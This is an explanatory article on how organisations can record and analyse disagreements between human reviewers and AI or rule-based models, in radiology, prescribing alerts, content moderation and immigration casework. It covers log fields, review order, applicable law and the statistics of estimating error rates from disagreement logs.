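# Recorded disagreements between human reviewers and AI models as a signal for audit and oversight

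## What counts as a disagreement between a reviewer and a model

A disagreement log records cases in which a human reviewer and a model gave different answers, in enough detail for someone to examine them later. The reviewer may be a radiologist, a doctor writing a prescription, an examiner or a content moderator. The model may be anything from a fixed rule that warns about drug interactions to a large language model that grades essays. Hospitals, testing companies and online platforms keep such logs or could assemble them from records they already hold. Auditors can use the logs to look for errors by the reviewer or the model. A disagreement is a reason to investigate, but auditors usually need more evidence to explain it.

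Take an emergency scan of the head. A radiologist looks at the CT images and reports them as normal. Software that searches scans for bleeding inside the skull marks a bleed on the same images. At least five things could lie behind this:

- The model is wrong. It has taken a speck of calcium for blood.
- The reviewer is wrong, and has overlooked a thin layer of blood under the skull.
- The rule or category is unclear. The scan shows a trace of blood left over from an operation, and nobody has settled whether that counts as a bleed.
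- The two had different information. The radiologist could open last year's scan, while the software had only today's.
- The reviewer agreed with the finding but chose another action. The radiologist saw the trace, thought it would change nothing in the patient's treatment, and left it out of the report.

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning et al., 2021) compared a commercial detector's output with radiologists' original reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. A neuroradiologist who knew neither answer reviewed the 162 scans on which they differed. When only the software flagged a bleed, it was right in 29 of 117 cases, or about one in four. When only the radiologist reported one, the radiologist was right in 33 of 43, or about three in four. The other two cases were inconclusive. These ratios come from one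 product in one network of hospitals, but they are a reason to record whether the reviewer or the model reported the finding when the two disagree.

Radiologists and detection software often work from different information. Radiologists can consult the patient's history, earlier scans and extra views of the same scan, whereas the software usually works from a single set of slices. Kundisch and colleagues show two bleeds that the software missed. A scan from earlier the same year helped to distinguish them from calcium.

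Unclear rules matter more in content moderation, by at least one count. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) took 6,760 cases in which a model and Reddit's human moderators had reached different decisions, and had a second language model check whether the first model's decision could follow from the written rules. In 5,449 of them (80.6 per cent) it could, either because the rules allowed both outcomes or because the moderators had applied an unwritten norm. Only the other 1,311 counted as model errors. That split probably understates the model's errors. A decision can be consistent with the rules and still be wrong, and an approval requires only the absence of a violation, so a model that lets too much through will tend to look defensible. The check against human judgment also covered only 30 cases. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. O'Herlihy and Català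 audited the same 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community three times, changing only how much of the rules the auditing model could read. It classed 18.2 per cent of the decisions as ones that could have gone either way when it had only the rule headings, and 7.4 per cent when it had the full text.

The last explanation, agreement on the finding but not on what to do, is easiest to see in prescribing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors who dismissed warnings from prescribing software. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who answers "will monitor" is not disputing that the two drugs interact. Other reasons suggest that the doctor and the software had different information, for example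 because a medication list was out of date or an entry in the allergy record was wrong.

### The four cells

When a reviewer and a model both answer a yes-or-no question that has one correct answer, each is either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for each combination. At a Stockholm emergency hospital, an on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each of 3,902 head scans as part of routine work, and a specialist had read it again within a few days. The researchers ran three commercial detectors on the same scans and re-examined every scan that either radiologist or any detector had called positive or uncertain. They confirmed 176 bleeds, on which the on-call radiologist and the best of the three detectors compare as follows.

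| | Model right (flagged the bleed) | Model wrong (missed it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right (reported the bleed)** | 142: agreement | 10: disagreement |
| **Reviewer wrong (missed it)** | 17: disagreement | 7: agreement |

A log of disagreements between these two would contain 27 of the 176 cases. With yes-or-no answers, it can contain only the two cells in which one is right and the other wrong, because two judges who are both right or both wrong have given the same answer. The seven bleeds that both missed are shared errors, cases in which reviewer and model agree on the same wrong answer. A record kept between the two would not distinguish these bleeds from scans that were clear. Järlevi and colleagues know about the seven only because the specialist or one of the other detectors flagged them.

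This check would still miss any error that all five readers shared. They all called 3,517 scans clear, and nobody looked at those again. Järlevi and colleagues concede that subtle bleeds may be among them, though they think few would matter clinically. Kundisch and colleagues, who also checked only discrepancies, call the chance of a wrong agreement "vanishingly small". That may be fair per scan, since seven in 3,902 scans is about 0.2 per cent. But seven in 176 bleeds is 4 per cent, and the hospital is worried about missed bleeds.

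The table holds only if both of its assumptions do. A reviewer and a model can differ and both be wrong if there are more than two possible answers, or both be right if the rules permit two answers, as they often did on Reddit. Agreement on Reddit can also hide another kind of failure. In about 6 per cent of the decisions that O'Herlihy and Català audited, the model and the moderator agreed on an outcome for which the auditing model found no support in the rules.

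### Kinds of disagreement

A disagreement is blind if the reviewer answered before seeing the model's answer. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, arranged this at the Geneva University Hospitals by sending the software's results to an archive that the radiologists reading the scans could not open. Over 2,153 scans, the trainees missed 12 bleeds, six of which the software had flagged. The software missed 53 bleeds and flagged 101 scans that had none. Because neither side could have influenced the other, these differences are cleaner evidence about both than most logs provide. However, the reference standard, the answer treated as correct, was the supervising radiologist's final report, which the supervisor wrote by checking the trainee's draft, so the comparison may favour the trainees. One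 of the six bleeds that only the software flagged was residual blood from an operation, and it is hard to say whether the trainee overlooked it or thought it unremarkable.

An override is a reviewer's decision to act against a model's recommendation after seeing it. Unlike in a blind disagreement, the reviewer has in principle considered the model's answer and rejected it, sometimes with a stated reason. But a reviewer can only override a recommendation the model has made, so if prescribing software fails to give a warning it should have given, there is no override to record. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, keeps other disagreements out of the record.

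A high override rate also doesn't measure how often a model errs. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Whether an alert was sound and whether the doctor responded appropriately are separate questions. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* assessed both for 382 alerts and found only 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. The study chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so this figure is weak evidence about alerts in general. But it does show that alerts can be irrelevant even when nobody overrides them. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and since only 28 of all the alerts were relevant, at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant.

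If an examiner gives an essay four marks and a program gives it three, someone has to decide whether a one-mark gap is large enough to log as a disagreement. A program that marks every essay half a mark low might never produce a gap large enough to log, even though it is wrong in the same direction every time. Many yes-or-no answers are also based on a score. A detector that computes a probability of bleeding needs a threshold to flag a scan, and moving the threshold changes the number of disagreements even if the radiologist and the underlying model stay the same.

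In a successful user appeal, another kind of disagreement, a platform or an outside body reverses a decision after the person affected contests it. Unlike the other kinds, this includes a further judgment, but the people who appeal select the cases. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed through the platforms' own systems. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) puts the share at about three-quarters for disputes that users took to this outside body and in which it could review the content. Neither number is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people with a weak case or no interest in the outcome mostly don't appeal, and someone whose rule-breaking post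 wrongly stayed up has no reason to complain. An auditor also needs to find out whether a model, a moderator or both made the original decision, which takes some work, before counting a reversal for or against either.

### What the logs are for, and where they came from

People keep these records to find model error, reviewer error or misconduct, and change over time in either party. In a search for model error, *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that strongly negative comments from doctors overriding an alert tended to go with a broken alert rule. Exam boards look for reviewer error when they compare an examiner's marks with a machine's check score. People looking for change over time study the pattern across months and pay little attention to single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone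 corrects one output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs in order to repair the system. Each override is an act of real-time oversight, but a log of them is mostly useful for systemic oversight. The paper's worked example is also a head-scan detector, with software that records diagnoses for audit, a senior radiologist who reviews decisions and a safety officer who watches for drift in the model.

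It is difficult to use the same disagreement log to find both model errors and reviewer errors, because people looking for one party's errors tend to use the other party's judgment as the standard. Without further evidence, the log cannot support both interpretations of the same case.

The practice of recording disagreements seems to have developed separately in medicine, exam scoring and content moderation. Radiology departments had specialists re-read trainees' work long before there was software to compare with either. Once prescribing systems began to warn doctors, researchers began to collect the reasons doctors gave for overriding the warnings; the earliest data in the review by Poly and colleagues date from 2000. In exam scoring, two people scored the same essay and a third settled any large gap. In the late 1990s, a scoring program replaced one of the two scorers in some large tests.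 In content moderation, the record began with complaints, which the European Union's Digital Services Act later gave users a legal right to make. These separate origins may be why the terms differ, with "discrepancy" used in radiology, "override" in prescribing and "appeal" on platforms.

### Disagreement as information about the case

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that when two judges disagree, asking which one made a mistake is often the wrong place to start. In all three fields, that is the natural first question. Aroyo and Welty were building test data for programs that read medical text, and asked groups of online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". The usual practice was to treat a split vote as a sign of careless workers or poor instructions. Aroyo and Welty held that disagreement is "not noise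 but signal", and that it may carry information about the sentence or the categories as well as the worker.

Two of their sentences link antibiotics with typhus. One states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment, and the workers all chose "treats". The other says that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this sentence because it does not clearly express either. In another example, workers could not agree whether a sentence about a contrast agent and a disease expressed "cause" or "side effect", and most experts could not tell either, because the official definitions draw a distinction that ordinary sentences rarely make.

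Aroyo and Welty borrow a triangle from the theory of meaning, whose corners are a sign, the person interpreting it and the thing it refers to. In their task these are the sentence, the worker and the relation, and each gets its own scores. They represent each sentence as a vector of the votes for each relation. A sentence's clarity is the cosine between that vector and the unit vector for the relation with the most votes, so it equals 1 if everyone chose the same relation and falls as the votes scatter. A worker's score is the average cosine between that worker's choices and those of everyone else on the same sentences. The step most worth copying is that they remove the least clear sentences before scoring any worker, so that workers who were given unclear sentences don't look careless. They report that the worker scores were then more than 90 per cent effective at identifying poor workers.

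A disagreement log usually holds only two answers per case, whereas Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the spread of votes settled. The log therefore cannot show how much each of the three corners contributed to a single disagreement, but it can do something similar over many cases. If many reviewers differ from the model on one category, the category deserves a look before the reviewers do, while a reviewer who differs from the model on cases that colleagues find easy deserves a look first. A model's errors can also form a pattern. One of the Stockholm detectors mistook 110 structures for blood, and 85 of them were the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or a neighbouring sinus.

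An auditor need not accept their larger claim that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and close to consensus. Whether a patient is bleeding, for example, does not depend on how people vote. The more modest point has been slow to spread. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise a standard approach to labelling that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

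One finding conflicts with the Reddit results. Aroyo and Welty found that making guidelines more detailed reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because it forced people to make choices they did not believe in. O'Herlihy and Català found that fuller rules made more decisions determinate, and treat that as a gain. The two tasks probably differ in what makes an answer correct. A community's rules decide what its moderators should remove, so writing more of them down can settle a case, but an annotation manual doesn't determine what a sentence means.

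## What has to be recorded, and in what order

Aroyo and Welty could tell an unclear sentence from a careless worker because they had kept every vote and knew who cast it. A hospital or exam board usually has only two answers per case, so it also needs to record what information the reviewer and the model each had, who answered first, and what happened afterwards. Some of this is impossible to recover later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri thinks that six months later many organisations could show that the override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or which version of the model was running, though the post gives no figures for this. Royce Priem replies on the same page that what the clinician saw, and whether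 it was still possible to intervene, exist only at the moment of the decision and cannot be reconstructed later.

### One record, field by field

Each record should start with a case identifier, the date, and either a copy of the model's input or a link to a version that nobody can alter. If a nurse corrects a medication list after the model issues a drug warning, the warning will look baseless to an auditor who later opens the file. Without the original input, the auditor cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or worked from an old list. The hospital should also record every case, including those where the reviewer and model agree, so that auditors can calculate the disagreement rate and check a sample of agreements for shared errors.

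The model version covers everything that could change the answer: the release number, the threshold and, for a language model, the instructions and rules in its prompt. In the Reddit audit, the number of decisions that the auditing model classed as ambiguous more than doubled when it was given only the headings of the rules. If disagreements rise and the log has no version field, an auditor cannot tell whether the reviewers changed or the vendor updated the model.

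The log should keep the model's original output for every case, including those it did not flag. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a trial called WISeR in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that 84 per cent were approved after clinicians reviewed them. It concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI did not approve. The arithmetic works (22 points out of 38) if the clinicians let every AI approval stand. But "did not approve" could mean that the AI recommended refusal, or only that it passed the request to a clinician without a recommendation. A clinician who approves the request disagrees with the AI only in the first case. A record of each output could distinguish the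 two cases, which the percentages alone cannot do.

Confidence is the score behind the model's answer. At a threshold of 0.50, a scan that scored 0.51 is a closer call than one that scored 0.98, and an auditor needs the scores to tell whether the disagreements are mostly close calls. The auditor can also use the scores to recount the disagreements at another threshold, but only if the reviewers answered blind, because reviewers who saw the model's flags were responding to them. Asking reviewers how sure they were is also useful, because cases in which both sides were confident but disagreed are good ones to investigate first.

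The log should then show what the reviewer saw, including whether and how the model's answer appeared on the screen and which other material the reviewer opened, such as last year's scan. Without this record, an auditor cannot tell whether a radiologist rejected the software's finding or never noticed it, or whether a disagreement came from a difference in skill or in information.

The reviewer's first judgment is the answer they gave before seeing the model's, and the final judgment is the one that took effect. An auditor needs the first to tell whether the model changed the reviewer's mind, and the final one to tell what was done for the patient. If the reviewer's judgment exists only as a written report, someone must extract an answer comparable to the model's from the text, which introduces errors.

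A stated reason helps to separate the possible explanations for a disagreement, such as a wrong model, an unclear rule or a different choice of action. Fixed options are easy to count, but they cover only the reasons their designer foresaw. Free text can reveal others. Aaron and colleagues, for example, found broken alert rules by reading doctors' angry comments. Reviewers should give their reason at the time of the disagreement, because "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect, as Mototsugu Shiraki warns in the same discussion as Phiri and Priem. Even a prompt and honest reason may be incomplete, and a busy doctor may choose the first option on the menu.

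Time taken runs from when the case appears to when the reviewer decides. It is evidence of whether the reviewer examined the case at all. Someone who accepts 40 recommendations in two minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and has probably not read the files. Long times are harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have been thinking or may have been interrupted.

The record can identify reviewers by code, as long as each person always has the same one. Without a consistent code, an auditor who sees 50 disagreements cannot tell whether they come from 50 reviewers or from one. Recording each reviewer's grade and experience also helps, because trainees and specialists often handle different cases.

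The field for the later outcome starts empty. A second reading, a follow-up scan, an appeal or a re-mark may fill it, and the entry should record who settled the matter and whether they knew the two earlier answers. Without this field, the log can show how many disagreements there were but not who was right. Outcomes need careful interpretation because the decision may have affected them. If a doctor heeds a warning and cancels the drug, nobody learns whether the patient would have reacted to it.

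### Three orders of work

The order in which the reviewer and the model answer determines whether the log contains a first judgment. Three arrangements are common.

In the first arrangement, the reviewer answers without ever seeing the model's output, so every case has a blind reading, but the reviewer gets no help from the model. In the Geneva study, supervisors checked the drafts of the trainees who had read without the software's results. In a hospital without that check, a bleed that only the software had found could go untreated until someone compared the reviewer's answers with the software's.

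In the second arrangement, the model answers first and the reviewer accepts or overrides its answer. This takes the least staff time, and saving staff time is usually why an organisation bought the software. But an acceptance could mean that the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone, that the model persuaded the reviewer, or that the reviewer did not look. The log does not show which of these happened, and experiments on how far people rely on machine advice give good reason to take the last two seriously.

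In the third arrangement, the reviewer answers, sees the model's output and may then revise. This records a blind answer and still lets the model help. Suppose that, over 1,000 cases, the reviewer's first answer differs from the model's in 100. After seeing the model's answer, the reviewer switches to it in 60 of these and keeps the first answer in 40. Of the 60 switches, 45 correct a mistake and 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one. A log of the first answer, the model's answer and the final answer contains all 100 initial disagreements and all 60 switches, and adjudication can identify the 15 harmful ones. If the reviewer had seen the model's answer from the start and reached the same final answers, the log would contain only the 40 overrides. The 15 errors that the model had helped to cause would be recorded as agreements.

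This arrangement saves no labour, because reviewers must read every case in full without help and then take time to reconsider. They may take less care over the first answer if they know they can revise it, or be reluctant to withdraw an answer once they have committed to it. The software has to lock the first answer before it reveals the model's, or reviewers in a hurry will look at the model's answer first and fill in their "blind" answer afterwards.

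Hiding the output may not be enough to make a reading blind. Some detection software moves scans with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list, so a scan's position reveals the model's answer. Blinding also only prevents the model's answer on that case from influencing the reviewer. The reviewer and the model can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same textbook cases.

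An organisation that cannot have every case read unaided can hide the model's output from reviewers on a random sample. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month and hides the output on 3 per cent of them. If reviewer and model differ on 24 of those 300, the disagreement rate is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to show how many disagreements the ordinary procedure hides. The sample is much less useful for measuring missed bleeds, because at the rate of bleeds in the Stockholm study, 300 scans would include about 14, of which the on-call radiologists would miss about two. The hospital would need to pool many months of samples or use a larger one.

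### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

A reviewer who reaches a different answer from the model may not record it. If overriding the model requires a written reason and accepting its answer takes one click, some reviewers will accept when their doubts are slight or they have little time, and the log will undercount disagreement.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action staff might consider on a person's file. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the Home Office's description of how it works. Business rules include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, and the resulting recommendations are returned in order of priority. Staff accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not. The Home Office says that it sets no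 targets for acceptances or rejections, and that the tool "is not trained" and does not make decisions automatically. By this account, IPIC is a set of fixed rules, closer to a drug-interaction alert than to a language model.

Privacy International, a campaign group, examined documents about the tool that the Home Office had disclosed, including staff training materials. It found that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and argues that this pushes them towards accepting. The recommendations concern matters as serious as deportation and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office's answer about targets removes one possible pressure on its staff but not this one, because an official with no target still has less to write after accepting. The design alone cannot show how strong the effect is in IPIC. The Home Office could find out by having some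 officials, chosen at random, explain both acceptances and rejections, or neither.

Suppose officials privately disagree with 200 of 1,000 recommendations, but in 60 of these cases they don't think the point is worth writing a paragraph about. The log then shows 140 rejections. The missing 60 will tend to be borderline cases, cases from the end of a long shift and cases that went to people who dislike writing. An auditor who compares two officials' rejection rates may therefore be comparing their willingness to fill in the form. If the ministry later shortens the form and rejections rise to 180, the rules may look worse even though neither they nor the officials' opinions have changed.

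The simplest remedy is to require the same effort for both answers, for example one click on a short list of reasons for accepting or rejecting. Written reasons contain more information, but asking for them on every case takes time and soon produces many entries that read "agree". It may be better to ask for them on a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, after the reviewer has committed to an answer.

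### What the law requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on such a log, all of them about systems the Act classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include exam marking and several uses in immigration, but not content moderation. Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and that they be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months.

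None of the three explicitly requires an organisation to record an override or the reason for it. An override could count as an event that Article 12 covers, but the article leaves that open for most systems. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

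These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or who the human overseer is. The second complaint is a little unfair given Article 26, but an organisation that wants a useful log will have to choose most of the fields itself.

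*Human review*, from the ICO, the UK regulator, tells organisations to log each time a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. An organisation that did only this would have the same imbalance as IPIC, with an explanation for every override and none for an acceptance. A later passage avoids this by asking organisations to log reviewers' decisions in general, along with what the reviewers considered in reaching them. The guidance sets out how to meet the regulator's expectations and is not a statute, but it links those expectations to duties under data protection law, where the legal weight of a human review depends on whether it was meaningful.

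In the United States, the closest thing to a duty to record disagreements applies to software developers. Hospitals rely on federally certified record systems to take part in some Medicare programmes, and one of the certification rules, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support. According to *Decision support interventions* (2024), the government's guide to the rule, the software must let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder derived from a clinical guideline. It must also let selected staff export that feedback in a form a computer can process. The export must contain at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback they gave, the date and the location.

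The record need not include a model version, a first judgment, the time taken or a later outcome. The clause covers evidence-based interventions but not the tools that most people would call AI, because the rule treats "predictive" interventions, which learn from data, as a separate category. A hospital could therefore export doctors' feedback on a vaccination reminder but would have no equivalent right for a score that predicts sepsis. Drug-interaction warnings, the subject of most research on overrides, also seem to fall outside the clause, because the rule lists them separately.

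The government published the final revision of the rule, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then the existing text applies. Nonalgorithmic reports that HTI-5 ends developers' duty to provide 31 items of information about each predictive tool, including how they validated it and how they will monitor it, and their duty to manage its risks. The government argued that clinicians seldom opened this information during care and that the cost discouraged investment. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. Neither cut affects the feedback export, but Nonalgorithmic does not say whether HTI-5 changes that clause in another way. Hospitals that depend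 on the export would be wise to write it into their contracts and to ask for the same data on predictive tools.

### Who may see the reviewer's record

A log with all the fields described above contains personal data about the people whose cases it describes and the people who reviewed them. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' data, some of it sensitive, through IPIC and a second tool that deals with electronic monitoring. An audit log can add to such processing by creating another copy of the case file. A link to the original avoids the copy, but it fails as evidence if someone edits or deletes the original. An organisation may therefore have to keep a snapshot of the few items the model used and restrict access to it.

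The log records reviewers' work minute by minute, so it could show who is slow, who disagrees with the software most often and whose decisions others reverse. Removing all names would protect reviewers but defeat some of the log's purposes. For example, the ICO advises organisations to have a way to re-review decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer", and nobody can find that reviewer's other decisions in an anonymous log.

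A workable compromise is to identify reviewers by code in routine analysis and give the key to someone outside their line of management, with written conditions for using it. The American rule does part of this by restricting the export to "a limited set of identified users". Codes protect reviewers poorly in a small department, where anyone with the rota can see who was the only radiologist on duty on a Sunday night. Reports that go to many readers should therefore combine enough reviewers or shifts that no individual can be identified. A vendor that needs feedback to repair its model usually doesn't need the codes.

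How managers use the records also affects what the records contain. If managers treat a high override rate as a fault, reviewers can lower it by accepting more recommendations, and the log will show more agreement whether or not the decisions have improved. Telling reviewers in advance who can see their records, and for what purpose, reduces the incentive to do this. But promises of confidentiality have limits, especially in public bodies. The Texas figures became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the Medicare trial through a lawsuit.

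Data protection law discourages keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but some outcomes take years to appear. A cancer that both a radiologist and a detector missed may be found only at the next screening. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have nothing to compare with that diagnosis. It can instead keep the answers, dates and version numbers for longer and delete the reviewer's code sooner, but it has to decide this before the first deletion date.

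## Estimating error rates from a log of disagreements

An organisation that has recorded the reviewer's and the model's answers on every case can count their disagreements directly, but it usually wants to know how often each is wrong. For a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, simple arithmetic relates the disagreement rate to the two error rates.

Every reviewer error is either one that the model avoided or a shared error, and the model's errors divide in the same way. Adding the two judges' errors together therefore counts each disagreement once, because exactly one of them was wrong, and each shared error twice. As a share of all cases:

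reviewer error rate + model error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × shared-error rate

Among the 176 bleeds in the Stockholm study, for example, the on-call radiologists missed 24 and the best detector missed 17. These 41 misses consist of 27 disagreements, where only one side missed the bleed, and seven shared errors, each counted twice.

A log contains the disagreement rate but not the rate at which the reviewer and the model are both wrong. Suppose that over 10,000 cases the reviewer is wrong in 10 per cent and the model in 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong in 5 per cent of the 1,000 cases the reviewer gets wrong, so both are wrong in 50 cases. But some cases are hard for everyone, so suppose instead that both are wrong in 300.

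| | Independent errors | 300 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,550 | 8,800 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 950 | 700 |
| Only the model wrong | 450 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 300 |
| **Disagreements** | 1,400 | 900 |

The second log has 500 fewer disagreements, though neither the reviewer nor the model has become more accurate. A manager who saw the count fall from 1,400 to 900 over a year might think accuracy had improved, when the two had only begun to make the same mistakes.

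Given the 900 disagreements, the two error rates must add up to at least 9 per cent, so at least one judge has an error rate of 4.5 per cent or more. The disagreements set no useful maximum, because both judges could be wrong in any number of the 9,100 cases where they agree.

With more than two possible answers, the right-hand side of the identity must also include the rate at which both judges are wrong in different ways. For example, an essay that deserves five marks but gets three from the examiner and four from the program adds one disagreement but two errors. Agreement is also better evidence of a correct answer when there are more possible answers, at least if errors are independent. With five possible answers and wrong ones spread evenly, two judges who are both wrong would agree only a quarter of the time. In practice, wrong answers are seldom spread evenly, because some are more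 tempting than others. Where the rules permit two answers, an auditor has to subtract the disagreements in which both judges were right.

### Checking only the disagreements

Most organisations that check decisions check the disagreements, because each one contains an error. Discrepant analysis uses these checks to estimate error rates. A better judge settles every disagreement, and the analyst counts every agreement as correct.

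In the second log, a perfect judge would find the reviewer wrong in 700 of the 900 disagreements and the model wrong in 200. Discrepant analysis would then give error rates of 7 per cent and 2 per cent, when the true rates are 10 and 5. Both estimates are too low by the shared-error rate of three percentage points, and checking the disagreements more carefully would not correct them.

The difference between the two error rates is five points whether or not shared errors are counted, because they add equally to both rates. An auditor can therefore tell from the disagreements alone whether the reviewer or the model makes fewer mistakes on these cases, and how many fewer. But the ratio calculated from disagreements is too high. The reviewer appears to make three and a half times as many errors as the model, but actually makes twice as many.

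The method comes from laboratory medicine, where it caused a long argument in the 1990s. The older test for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was to try to grow the bacterium in culture, which misses some infections. New tests that copied the bacterium's DNA many times could find infections that culture missed. Treating culture as correct would have counted these as false alarms, so researchers retested specimens that were positive only on the new test and reclassified the patient as infected if the second result confirmed the first. Hadgu, in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (*Lancet*, 1996), and Miller, in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis* (1998), criticised this practice. Lipman and Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is.

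Green, Black and Johnson offered a qualified defence in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998). For specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears, they concluded that the bias was small and generally less than the bias from treating culture as always correct. For sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

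An invented example shows how false positives from culture can distort the estimate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture finds 400 of them, and the new test finds 475, including 95 of the 100 that culture missed, with no false positives. If culture has no false positives either, retesting raises the number of people classed as infected to 495. The new test found 475 of these, or 96 per cent, which is close to its true sensitivity of 95 per cent. Now suppose culture gives a false positive for 1 per cent of the uninfected, or 95 people. These people are also classed as infected, so the new test appears to have missed them when it was right. Its apparent sensitivity drops to 475 out of 590, or about 81 per cent. The laboratory doesn't discover the mistake because it retests only specimens on which the new test alone was positive. A hospital has the same problem if it investigates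 bleeds flagged only by its software but never those reported only by its radiologists.

Part of the dispute was over whether discrepant analysis was at least better than trusting the older test. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that there is no general answer. Discrepant analysis always raises the estimates for the new test, but trusting the older test can also produce badly wrong estimates. They cite a hypothetical test that detects 98 per cent of infections but appears to detect only 67 per cent because of errors in the test used to judge it.

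An analyst who treated the reviewer as correct would count all 900 disagreements in the second log as model errors and put the model's error rate at 9 per cent. That is four points too high, while the 2 per cent from discrepant analysis is three points too low. If the model and the reviewer shared 400 errors instead of 300, the estimates would be 7 per cent and 1 per cent, and treating the reviewer as correct would come closer to the true 5 per cent. Discrepant analysis gives the better estimate of the model's error rate as long as the model shares fewer than a third of the reviewer's errors, but an auditor who has only the log doesn't know that proportion.

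The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the question to its advisory panels in February 1998. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which grew out of that meeting, tells companies not to report estimates made in this way. In one of its examples, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, and a reference standard shows that the new test is right on eight of the other nine. If an analyst corrects the older test's result in those eight cases and changes nothing else, apparent agreement rises from 211 of 220 (95.9 per cent) to 219 of 220 (99.5 per cent).

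In the example, the reference standard also gives the right answer for the 211 people on whom the two tests agreed. Both tests were wrong about seven of them. They missed six people who had the condition and gave a false alarm for one who did not. The new test therefore made eight errors and the older one 15, and the total of 23 equals the nine disagreements plus twice the seven shared errors. From the corrected table, the new test's sensitivity would be 45 out of 46, or 97.8 per cent, but its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86.3 per cent. Specificity hardly changes, from 100 per cent in the table to a true 99.4 per cent, which fits what Green and colleagues found. The six missed cases have a much larger effect on sensitivity because only 51 people have the condition.

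This procedure can only raise apparent agreement, because the analyst only moves cases from disagreement to agreement. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would also raise it.

### Checking some of the agreements

Estimating the errors that reviewers and models share requires checking cases where they agree. The FDA considers this essential for an unbiased estimate, but a random sample of those cases is enough.

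Suppose a perfect judge checks all 900 disagreements in the second log and a random sample of 500 of the 9,100 agreements. The judge should find 16 or 17 shared errors in the sample, which scales up to about 300 among all the agreements, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 140. Adding these to the errors found in the disagreements gives error rates of 10 per cent for the reviewer and 5 per cent for the model, each plus or minus 1.4 points. A sample of 100 agreements would have a margin of more than 300 shared errors, too wide to be much use, and a sample of 2,000 would reduce it to about 60.

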